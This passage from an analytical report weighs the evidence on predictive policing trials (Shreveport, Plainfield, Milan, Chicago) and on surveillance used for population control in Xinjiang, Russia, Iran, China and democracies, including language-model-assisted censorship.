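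### Forecasts that police did not follow

Mali, Bronkhorst-Giesen and den Hengst, Dutch police researchers who evaluated a national pilot, concluded in *Predictive policing* that however good a forecast is, the result depends on what police do with it. In a 2012 trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, police did little with the forecasts.

The Shreveport police built their own model to find blocks at high risk of property crime. Three districts received maps from the model and funding for overtime patrols. Three similar districts used overtime to patrol places with recent clusters of crime, so the trial compared forecasts with ordinary hot-spot policing. RAND evaluated the trial and found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts.

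Police only partly followed the plan. Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on tactics, but they never did. Two districts under one commander used dedicated teams that questioned people about local property crime. The third district sent officers who also had to answer ordinary calls, and they concentrated on drugs and truancy. The hours officers put in fell by more than 60% over the trial.

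In the first four months, when effort was highest, property crime in the two districts with dedicated teams fell by 35% relative to their comparison districts. RAND could not tell whether the teams caused the drop, which did not last. The trial covered only six districts, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It is weak evidence that the forecasts were bad, but better evidence that a police department may struggle to keep patrolling the forecast areas even with extra money.

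Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, barely used their forecasts. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) examined 23,760 forecasts that Geolitica made for the city between February and December 2018. Officers entered the forecast square during the right shift only 129 times, and police officials said that even those visits were coincidences. The forecasts therefore can't have had much effect on crime in Plainfield that year.

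### What a low match rate means

Plainfield is a good place to check the accuracy of Geolitica's forecasts because patrols ignored them. The Markup's reporters counted a match when a crime of the right type occurred in the right place during the right shift. They used squares slightly larger than Geolitica's to give the company the benefit of the doubt.

Of 5,722 forecasts of robbery or aggravated assault in squares that no officer visited, 32 (0.6%) matched a reported crime. For burglary forecasts, the match rate was 0.1%. The Markup concluded that the software did only slightly better than choosing locations at random.

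But even perfect forecasts would have had a low match rate, because Geolitica made far more forecasts than there were crimes. Plainfield had 336 reported crimes of the types Geolitica predicted. If each had matched a different one of the 23,760 forecasts, the match rate would have been 1.4%.

A fairer measure compares the share of crime inside the squares with the share of the city they covered. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so the squares for robbery and assault covered roughly 2% of the city at any one time. Of the 139 reported robberies and assaults, 20 fell inside them, or 14%, which is about seven times what randomly placed squares would be expected to contain. The burglary squares covered almost 4% of the city and contained eight of 116 burglaries, or 7%. That is about twice the share expected by chance, but with so few burglaries the difference could be luck. These figures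 don't show that Geolitica outperformed a hot-spot map. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, another former customer, wrote that officers felt their experience let them make similar predictions themselves.

Match rates can mislead for two other reasons. If a patrol scares off a burglar, a correct forecast looks wrong, although this hardly matters in Plainfield because officers rarely went to the predicted locations. Victims also don't report every crime. According to figures The Markup cites, only 41% of American victims of violent crime told the police.

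At this low match rate, a patrol would have to spend about 180 shifts in forecast squares to coincide with one reported robbery or assault. That is too rare to justify the patrols as a way to catch robbers in the act. To be worthwhile, they have to deter crime while taking little officer time, through short visits between other jobs.

### Predicting the next robbery in Milan

Milan's police had more success with a narrower task. Their software, KeyCrime, is meant to predict where and when particular robbers will strike next. It compares robberies of shops and banks to find those that may involve the same people or vehicle. Police then give patrols a description of the robbers, their usual targets and times, and a map of where to expect them.

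*Crime is Terribly Revealing* (Mastrobuoni, 2019) tests KeyCrime, a predictive policing program used in Milan. The Polizia and the Carabinieri both patrol the city and swap areas about every six hours, but only the Polizia used KeyCrime. A robber could hardly know which force would be on duty, so chance largely decided whether the force with the software dealt with a robbery.

For the first robbery in a series, when the software had no earlier robberies to work from, the two forces were equally likely to make an arrest. For later robberies, the Polizia were eight percentage points more likely to clear the case. Police cleared only 14% of robberies overall, so this is a large gain. The lack of a difference for first robberies suggests that the Polizia were not simply the better force.

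Mario Venturi, an officer who developed the software in his spare time, led the prediction team and later ran the company that sells it. Mastrobuoni did not work for the company, but the Polizia collected the data and decided which robberies belonged together. The comparison also can't separate the software's effect from the work of the four officers using it, who interviewed victims by phone the next day, collected camera footage and matched robbers partly by eye.

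The four officers could do all this because Milan had only about one and a half commercial robberies a day, with around 13 groups of robbers active in a typical month. About 70% of robberies showed some link to another, and most robbers struck again within two weeks. The officers could not have interviewed the victims of every phone theft in the city, and many of those thefts would have no recognisable pattern.

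Bank robberies in Milan also fell sharply after the software came into use in 2008, while the trend in other large Italian cities was less favourable. This fits the arrest figures, but other changes in the city could have contributed to the fall, so the comparison between the two forces is better evidence.

### Chicago's list of 426 people

In March 2013, the Chicago police gave district commanders a list of 426 people at high risk of involvement in gun violence. The first version of the model, built at the Illinois Institute of Technology, estimated each person's risk of becoming a murder victim. It counted how many of the people arrested with that person were later killed, and how many of those people's own co-arrestees were killed. Police staff then used their judgement to adjust the list.

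Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the programme for RAND in *Predictions put into practice*. They compared people on the list with others who had similar records and risk scores but were not on it. Over the following year, being on the list made no detectable difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed. Murder in the city was already falling, and the list did not speed up the fall.

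People on the list were, however, almost three times as likely as the matched group to be arrested for a shooting, though the numbers are small, with nine arrests among the 426 people listed and five in the matched group. Chicago police told the researchers that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, the list may have helped solve some cases, but officers were also treating a warning that someone might be killed as a reason to suspect him.

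Commanders received almost no guidance on how to protect the people on the list, and nobody had decided what police contact with them was for. In seven of the 22 districts, officers went looking for people on the list. In ten, officers were to talk to them only if they happened to notice them, and the other five mixed the two approaches. Saunders and colleagues observed 48 presentations by commanders at management meetings, and more than two thirds did not mention the list. People on it did, however, have more contact with police.

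The forecast was also much less useful than its relative risks suggest. People on the list were 233 times as likely to be murdered as the average Chicagoan with no criminal record, but only three of the 426 were among the city's 405 murder victims that year. Keeping everyone on the list alive would therefore have prevented less than 1% of the city's murders. That figure excludes any murders that people on the list committed.

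Later versions were apparently better. The developers reported that 29% of the 400 highest-ranked people on one version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If that is right, the list identified a group worth helping, and the lack of a plan became the greater problem. Chicago stopped using its risk scores in November 2019. The city's inspector general criticised the programme for unreliable scores, poor training and the use of arrests that had not led to convictions.

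### Risk combined with an offer

Focused deterrence also concentrates on a small number of people at high risk, but it tells them in advance what to expect. Police, social workers and respected local people meet members of violent groups, tell them that the shooting has to stop, offer help with work or drug treatment, and explain which penalties will follow if anyone in the group shoots again. Boston made the method famous in the 1990s, and researchers linked its programme to a 63% fall in youth murders.

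Saunders and colleagues cite a 2012 review that found such programmes promising. Most of the studies compared neighbourhoods or cities without random assignment, so they probably overstate the effect. Few followed the people who received the offer. The programmes also used local knowledge rather than software to choose people, which suggests that finding the right people was not the main obstacle.

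In one of Chicago's 22 districts, the commander or a deputy visited people on the list at home, with someone from a charity that could arrange services. Fewer than 5% of the people on the list were in that district, so the evaluation can't show whether the visits worked. Citywide visits of this kind would have required many more social workers and places in treatment.

### Feedback loops

Critics argue that forecasts can create the evidence that seems to confirm them. Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, but last year's records happen to show 60 offences in one and 40 in the other. Police patrol only the first, find 50 offences there and add them to the records. The totals are now 110 and 40, although the dealing has not changed, so the software rates the first district as an even higher risk and sends patrols back there.

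In *To Predict and Serve?*, Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published model on drug records from Oakland, California. Black residents would have been about twice as likely as white residents to encounter the patrols it recommended, although surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac added extra recorded crimes in the places that patrols would have visited, the model assigned those places an increasingly high risk of crime.

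Danielle Ensign and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, showed mathematically that if software learns only from crimes that patrols discover, it eventually sends nearly all patrols to the district with more crime, even if the difference is slight. Reports from the public weaken this effect, because people call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, but they may not remove it. One remedy is to give each discovered crime less weight in places that police patrol more.

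The argument is therefore strongest for drug offences and weakest for crimes such as burglary, which police mostly learn about from victims. The Los Angeles trial forecast only burglary, car theft and theft from cars. For these crimes, the loop may even work in reverse. If patrols deter burglars, fewer victims report burglaries, and the forecast no longer flags the square. But victims' reports can be biased too. The Markup notes that white victims are less likely than Black or Hispanic victims to report a crime, which would make white neighbourhoods look safer than they are.

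Systems that use information about suspects are more easily skewed by where police focus their attention. Chicago's list relied on arrests, and the Dutch national forecasting system counted how many known suspects lived near each map square, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*. If police watch one housing estate closely, they will find more suspects there, and the system will score its squares higher even if victims report no more crime.

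The main evidence in reply is *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), in which Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler compared arrests in the Los Angeles trial on days when police used the software's map and days when they used the analyst's. They found no significant difference in each ethnic group's share of arrests. Brantingham and Mohler founded PredPol, but the comparison is fair because the map was chosen at random each day.

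The trial showed that replacing these analysts with this software did not noticeably change whom police arrested in the short term. This is a narrower question than the one critics raise. The analysts' maps and the software's maps came from the same crime records, so they could have shared the same bias. The trial also could not show a feedback loop building up, because the two maps alternated in the same streets and everything police recorded went into the same files.

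In its wider investigation, The Markup found that Geolitica's forecasts fell disproportionately on poorer, Black and Latino neighbourhoods in 38 places. But in the 11 police departments that supplied arrest data, arrests in an area were no more common on days when the software forecast a crime there. The forecasts may not have distorted policing much, or other departments may have ignored them, as Plainfield did.

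### Closures, British plans and legal bans

Several of these programs have ended. Kent Police dropped PredPol in 2018. A senior officer said it had predicted crime well, but that it was harder to show that police had used the information to reduce crime. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, citing its budget. The Markup reports that Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023, and that SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot sensors, hired its engineers and began moving its customers to a similar product. SoundThinking had bought HunchLab, the program used in the Philadelphia trial, in 2018. Some American police departments may therefore still use forecasts under a different name.

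The Netherlands went furthest in adopting place-based prediction. Police considered their trials in Amsterdam a success and planned to extend the system to the whole country (DutchNews, *Dutch police to use data mining to predict burglary and muggings*, 2017). For ten years, the system scored 125-metre squares, and staff combined the scores with other police information before recommending where to send officers. Police began phasing it out on 1 December 2025, after a regular evaluation.

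In August 2025, the British government announced £4 million for prototypes of an interactive map that would use police, council and social services data to predict where crime is likely. It wants the map to cover England and Wales by 2030. The Ministry of Justice has also studied whether official records can help predict who will commit murder, and it describes this work as research only.

Santa Cruz, California, one of the first cities to try PredPol, banned predictive policing in 2020, and New Orleans and Oakland adopted restrictions soon afterwards. The United States has no national ban.

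Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime. The ban generally does not cover forecasts about places. It could rule out using a list of scores to decide whose homes officers visit, depending largely on how much human assessment is required. Courts may have to decide whether it is enough for an officer to glance at a score and approve it. The Act does not bind police in Britain.

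## Evidence on surveillance as a means of population control

In Xinjiang, a region of north-west China where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live, officials had clear orders about the people their software flagged, and they sent many of those people to detention camps without trial. Chicago's police, by contrast, gave commanders a list of 426 people with little guidance on how to use it.

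Xinjiang is the best-documented case of population control through surveillance. Discussions of such control often merge three claims: that governments use automated surveillance against whole groups, that it reduces dissent, and that it replaces human agents. Each claim needs different evidence. Leaked files can prove that governments use surveillance this way, but they provide little evidence of its effect on dissent. A fall in protests would not show how many human agents were needed to bring it about.

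### What the Xinjiang platform collects and flags

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines records about Xinjiang's residents and flags people for officials to investigate. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials used with the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it.

Some of the data came from cameras (some with facial recognition), checkpoints, and devices that detect nearby phones and computers. The platform also seems to have drawn on records of electricity use, petrol stations and parcel deliveries. Officials typed in much of the rest during home visits and street stops, down to a person's blood type and height in centimetres.

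The app listed 36 types of people for special attention. They included unofficial imams and people who had collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm", as well as people who seldom used their front door, had given up their smartphone or used too much electricity. The app also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and Skype.

Many flags appear to have come from simple rules that needed no artificial intelligence, such as investigating anyone who drove a car registered to somebody else. The platform then sent an official a "mission" to visit the person, ask set questions and record whether they seemed suspicious. Officials therefore decided, at least formally, whom to detain.

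Human Rights Watch had no password for the app and never saw the central system. The app's code is good evidence of what officials had to ask and look for, but it can't show how often each rule raised a flag or what happened to the people flagged.

### One week in June 2017

In 2019, journalists published a leaked document, *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), from the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command, the body running Xinjiang's security crackdown. In the week it covers, 19 to 25 June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures with about ten million residents, or roughly one resident in 400.

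| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "Education and training" (the camps) | 15,683 | 64% |
| Criminal detention | 706 | 3% |
| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |

Some of the bulletin's figures for individual prefectures don't add up, so the totals may contain errors too. If the totals are right, officials could have checked and cleared at most 419 people, or under 2%.

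Officials were struggling with the checks because some of the people on their lists had moved away or died, and others had phones or identity cards that someone else was using. In response, the command called people who were hard to check "risks within risks" and ordered work teams, local organisations and groups of neighbours to investigate households more thoroughly. Four days earlier, in *Bulletin No. 9* (2017), it had reported at least 4,122 people who had used the same identity card to open and close an account three or more times since September 2015. If the command meant phone accounts, an innocent person who often changed phone contracts might well fit that description.

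### The people on the Aksu list

The bulletin gives totals but no reasons for the detentions. Human Rights Watch (2020) found such reasons in a leaked spreadsheet listing more than 2,000 people detained in part of Aksu prefecture between 2016 and 2018.

The spreadsheet is probably genuine, although the sender remains anonymous. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the names as those of close relatives. According to the list, officials detained one woman, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms T, over four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. Researchers rang the number, and Ms T's sister answered.

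Other reasons for detention included studying the Quran without permission (in one man's case, in the mid-1980s), going to Turkey, repeatedly switching off a phone and being "generally untrustworthy". Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for only about 10% of the detentions, and in those cases they did not allege that the person had committed or planned violence. About four in five of that group were on the list because of a relative.

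The list includes only people who had been detained, so it can't show how many people were flagged but not detained. The June bulletin is better evidence on that, though it covers only one week. Together, the two leaks and the app are strong evidence that officials used automated flags to help choose people for mass detention, mostly for lawful behaviour.

### The Chinese government's account

The Chinese government says it was fighting terrorism, separatism and religious extremism. Xinjiang had suffered attacks, including the bombing of a market in its capital, Urumqi, in 2014. In a white paper in March 2019, the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in the region since 2014. It described the camps as vocational training centres, announced in December 2019 that all the trainees had graduated, and pointed to three years without a terrorist attack. Its embassy in London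 called the leaked papers fabricated.

The government's claim about attacks may be true, but outsiders can't check it because the government controls reporting from the region. Credible estimates suggest that officials detained up to a million people, which would probably stop some attacks even if officials chose the people at random. A lack of attacks is therefore poor evidence for the government's further claim that its technology targets criminals "with precision".

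The government's own figures count against that claim. Nearly 13,000 arrests in about five years is roughly 50 a week across all of Xinjiang. In the June week, officials detained more than 16,000 people in four prefectures. Even if everyone arrested was a terrorist, that is over 300 detentions for each terrorist arrested in an average week. The June week may have been unusually busy, but it would have to have been extremely atypical for the system to look precise.

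### Moscow and Tehran

In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained protester. Police found pictures of this online and arrested him in the metro a week later. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. It accepted that police had used facial recognition to find him, partly because they had no duty to record its use and Russia offered no other explanation.

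His case was one of many. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases in 2023 and reported that facial recognition had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. OVD-Info, a Russian rights group, recorded well over 100 people whom police stopped in the metro in 2022 to keep them away from protests. Police therefore used the cameras against activists, sometimes before they had done anything. It is unclear whether the cameras reduced protest, because Russia had also made criticism of its war in Ukraine a crime with long prison terms, which could have deterred people too. Tech Policy Press includes the metro's face-payment system in its account of research on how AI can enable authoritarianism, but a payment system alone is not evidence of political arrests.

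Iran has used surveillance to enforce its dress code for women. In March 2025, the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran described Nazer, an app that lets police and approved members of the public report a woman without a headscarf in a vehicle. Users enter the number plate, place and time, and the system texts the owner a warning that police may impound the vehicle. The mission also reported drones over Tehran and facial recognition at the entrance to a university there.

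Such a system needs few officers. Iranian police said in June 2023 that they had sent about a million warning texts in two months and confiscated around 2,000 cars, about one for every 500 texts. The mission's findings are good evidence that the authorities punished women this way, but many women in Tehran kept appearing in public with their hair uncovered. The texts may have made driving more stressful without changing what most recipients wore.

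### Protest and immigration enforcement in democracies

American police have used number-plate readers to look into protests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, analysed 12 million searches of Flock Safety's network from December 2024 to October 2025 and found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. Some of these searches may have concerned a real crime, such as an assault at a march. The logs don't show how many people police stopped or charged as a result.

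Immigration enforcement affects more people. The news site 404 Media reported in 2025 that local police had searched the same network on behalf of federal immigration officers, and that those officers were using an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by pointing a phone at their faces. According to testimony in an Oregon court case, the app gave two different names for one detained woman, both wrong. These reports show that data from ordinary policing has reached immigration officers and that the app makes mistakes. They don't give an error rate or show how many people officers would have detained without the app.

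In March 2025, Hungary's parliament allowed police to ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify and fine people who attended. Organisers put the crowd at Budapest Pride that June at well over 100,000, far more than in previous years, and police then announced that they would not take action against the marchers. The threat of facial recognition did not stop the march, and may have drawn some people to it.

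*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after unrest at home. This suggests that their leaders expect the technology to help control unrest, but does not show that it does.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

It is hard to measure whether surveillance reduces unrest, because police buy more surveillance software where they expect trouble. The places with the most software may therefore have the most protests even if the software works.

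Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people turn out to protest but which police can't control. They collected 9,267 media-reported events in China from 2014 to 2020, including protests, demands and threats. They then used a statistical procedure to choose, from 18 weather measures and their combinations, the conditions that best predicted local unrest when there was also unrest elsewhere in the country.

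They could then ask whether such "protest weather" caused less unrest where police had already bought more facial recognition. Leaving out the controls for place, date and local economy, their basic estimate is:

unrest = 0.92 × protest weather − 0.01 × software − 0.23 × (protest weather × software)

When the weather is one standard deviation more favorable to protest than average, a prefecture with an average amount of software has 0.92 standard deviations more unrest than usual. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more software, the increase is 0.68 standard deviations, so the additional software removes about a quarter of the extra unrest.

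In average weather, by contrast, the software makes almost no difference (0.01). The study is therefore decent evidence that facial recognition dampens surges of unrest, but little evidence that it lowers the everyday level. Cameras alone had no detectable effect and seemed to help only when police had also bought the software. This fits the idea that footage is of little use for control unless someone or something can identify the people in it.

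The main result is only borderline significant in the simplest version of the analysis, though clearer in others. Software purchases were also not random, and the police forces keen to buy may have had more informants or stricter commanders too. Beraja and colleagues tested some of these possibilities. Purchases by public bodies outside the police, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect, and controlling for police hiring barely changed the result.

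A further concern is that the data come from the news. Police forces with the most software would seem to have prevented protests if they were also the best at keeping them out of the media. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors generally leave local unrest alone, and they report similar results for protests, demands and threats. They don't claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability.

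### Surveillance and political arrests

Surveillance may also change what governments do to their opponents. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) argues that dictators who can't tell determined opponents from mildly unhappy citizens must spend money to keep everyone content, but that arresting the determined ones is cheaper once surveillance identifies them.

To test this, Xu used the gradual rollout of the Golden Shield, a national police project that began with population databases and identity tracking and later added street cameras. Counties that finished the first phase early raised their security spending by about 4% to 12% more than other counties, depending on the method, while their welfare spending grew more slowly.

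For the camera phase, Xu compared 660 pilot counties, which joined in three waves, with the rest of the country. The cameras added about 0.1 political prisoners per county per year. This increase is large relative to the average of 0.13, but it amounts to only about 60 more prisoners a year across all the pilot counties. The true number could be higher because the data cover only known cases.

The gap between pilot and other counties had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that police may have already arrested most of the dissidents they could find, or that the remaining ones had learned to hide. These explanations have opposite implications for how well surveillance works, and the data are not enough to tell which is right. Xu also did not measure dissent itself, so more arrests could mean that surveillance was suppressing opposition or that opposition was growing.

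Comparisons between countries don't settle whether surveillance helps governments control their populations. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) found that dictatorships that use more digital repression face a lower risk of protest. But digital repression also includes censorship and internet shutdowns, so the finding isn't specific to surveillance.

PRIO's sceptical commentary *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* presents China as perhaps the strongest test of whether AI empowers autocrats, and argues that autocrats do not simply benefit from it. The protests of November 2022 support some scepticism. People in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions on streets full of cameras, and a few called for Xi Jinping to resign. In the following days, police phoned or visited many participants,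 apparently after tracing their phones, and the protests faded. The government was also dropping the restrictions by then, so the end of the protests can't be attributed to surveillance alone.

### What purchase records leave out

Much of the research on Chinese surveillance relies on government contracts, because police publish little about how they use the equipment. ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*, for example, summarises an analysis of some 76,000 procurement notices from 2004 to 2020. The number of notices grew by nearly 1,900%, though some of that growth may have come from officials putting more of their notices online.

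Contracts record what an office intended to buy, but not whether the system worked, whether anyone watched the screens or whom police detained. Police may also keep their most sensitive purchases secret. The main analysis in *AI-tocracy* leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of police AI contracts in Xinjiang, so it is least informative about the region where control was most severe.

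Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, found that Chinese cities with denser camera networks had steeper falls in crime between 2014 and 2019, especially in crimes visible in public. To test whether the cameras caused the falls, they used the fact that cities with a local camera manufacturer tended to install more cameras. If they are right, many purchases that look like political control may have been at least partly for ordinary policing. But a city that buys cameras to reduce theft can still use them against protesters, so the stated purpose of a contract offers little protection.

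### Who does the watching in China

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that Chinese surveillance depends more on people than on technology. The ruling party had built networks of police, informants and neighbourhood officials long before it had facial recognition. From scattered local records, Pei estimates that about 1% of the population, or as many as 15 million people, act as informants. In an interview with Cheung (2024), Pei discusses the system as "preventive repression", which aims to stop opposition before it organises.

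Under China's grid system, cities divide neighbourhoods into small cells, and grid workers in each one monitor households and mediate disputes. State media have put the number of grid workers at about 4.5 million, or roughly one for every 300 people. The system was still growing in 2024, according to *Governance* (2024), a report by the CECC, a US government commission on China. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes how the government has merged digital technology with these grassroots organisations.

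Surveillance in Xinjiang required even more staff. From 2014, the authorities sent 200,000 officials from government offices, state companies and public institutions to visit and monitor residents, and later required officials to stay in Muslim homes. That is one official for every 65 Turkic Muslims, although the officials may not all have served at the same time.

Chinese authorities have used technology partly to manage their own frontline workers. The Xinjiang app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks. A study of 51,611 Chinese government contracts, summarised by the Population Studies and Training Center (2026) at Brown University, found the same practice on a wider scale. It separated surveillance of the public from surveillance of frontline workers through tools such as body cameras and phones that track grid workers. Each kind seemed able to reduce protest by itself.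 Software has not made grid workers unnecessary, or cities would have no reason to buy tools to check that they do their rounds.

The best evidence that machines replace people comes from *AI-tocracy*. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of new hires worked at desks instead of on patrol. But prefectures hired only about 59 officers a year on average, and the figures don't cover informants or grid workers. Xu found that security spending rose, which suggests that early surveillance systems did not save money overall, though some of the extra spending may have been for the systems themselves.

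### Language models and censorship

Software has a better chance of replacing people in online censorship, because deleting a post doesn't require police to visit anyone. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked collection of 133,000 examples prepared for a language model that would flag sensitive content, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. Unlike a keyword filter, such a model can recognise a veiled complaint that contains no banned words. The leak did not reveal who had built the system or how many censors, if any, it replaced.

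The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, described in December 2025 how Chinese authorities and companies were using AI in censorship, policing, courts and prisons. This shows how widely they want to use AI, but plans, such as one for an automated police station, are not evidence that the technology works.

In February 2026, OpenAI published a report on a Chinese campaign against critics abroad, drawn from the ChatGPT account of a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The campaign used AI models, but also hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Language models have improved quickly since these reports and could take over much of the reading, sorting and writing, but interrogating people, searching homes and guarding camps would still require staff.

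### Does a shortage of reviewers protect people?

A state that flags more people than it can check may still act against many of them. In Xinjiang, the state's limited capacity protected people only under some conditions.

An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that local quotas led officers to arrest people almost at random, including drunks and people who argued with neighbours. When the camps filled up, the authorities built more. Officials had too little time for checks and could meet a quota without them, so they wrongfully detained more people. The Aksu list includes a man whom officials sent to a camp because they could not rule out suspicion and would have needed to question him further.

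Later, overload had the opposite effect, and officers rarely marked anyone as suspicious. They were exhausted, and some may have felt guilty. The official said that "we wouldn't be able to finish the many verification tasks" if officers took them all seriously. When the platform lost track of a villager, officers would ask whether he had just been working in his fields, wait for a yes and report that all was well.

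Skipping the checks was dangerous for residents when officials had to make a certain number of arrests to finish a task, but it helped residents when officials had to complete a form.

The earlier condition for when an alert is worth answering explains why a state might prefer the first approach. With the values used there, officers should respond only if an alert has at least a 14% chance of being correct. If the state does not count detaining an innocent person as a harm, this threshold falls to 5%. If it sees a small benefit in the detention, because the arrest fills a quota or frightens the neighbours, the threshold can fall to zero, so that every alert is worth acting on. More accurate software or more reviewers would make little difference to such a state, because it has no reason to care about the errors.

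Individual officials faced similar incentives. The authorities also detained officials they considered disloyal, which made leniency risky, especially for officials from ethnic minorities. Nobody had to justify a detention to a court, and detainees had no lawyer. In a country where a wrongful arrest can lead to a lawsuit, a news story or the end of a career, the same shortage of staff gives police a reason to ignore doubtful alerts. Those consequences protect people from wrongful arrest, and a government could remove that protection without buying new technology.

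### People who expect to be watched

A state may not need to review much if people restrain themselves. Former residents of Xinjiang told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything of substance to relatives or neighbours, or on social media. One said that people did not know which apps or websites were illegal. Vague rules can suppress more than clear ones because people have to guess what is banned and may give up things that no official would have noticed.

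There is evidence of this in democracies too. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the June 2013 revelations about the National Security Agency, although reading them was legal. This drop doesn't measure how many people gave up more important activities.

The self-restraint that surveillance produces may not last. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, found that new surveillance in China raised everyday compliance at first, but that the effect faded as people got used to it and reconsidered the risk of breaking rules. A driver who passes a camera every day for a year without being fined may reasonably conclude that nobody is checking. To keep people afraid, the state has to punish someone from time to time, which requires staff.

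People also react to what they think surveillance is for. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) reports two survey experiments with over 2,000 Chinese respondents, in which support for surveillance fell when people learned that the aim was to monitor or repress them. This doesn't mean that they would resist, because telling a researcher that one dislikes surveillance is much safer than protesting against it.

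Fear controls people best when obedience keeps them safe. If police detain one in 100 critics but hardly any loyal citizens, people have good reason to stay quiet. That reason is weaker if police detain people almost at random to fill quotas, because a quiet person is then not much safer than a critic. Mass detention can still prevent protest by locking up potential organisers, but indiscriminate arrests partly undermine the self-restraint that would reduce the need for policing.

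Krakowski (2022) argues that heavy surveillance can also drive people to protest. In Krakowski's study of communist Poland, towns exposed to secret police officers had more protests but less sabotage. Informants could probably help police stop a few people planning to damage a factory, but they also angered many others, who did not need secrecy to protest in the street.
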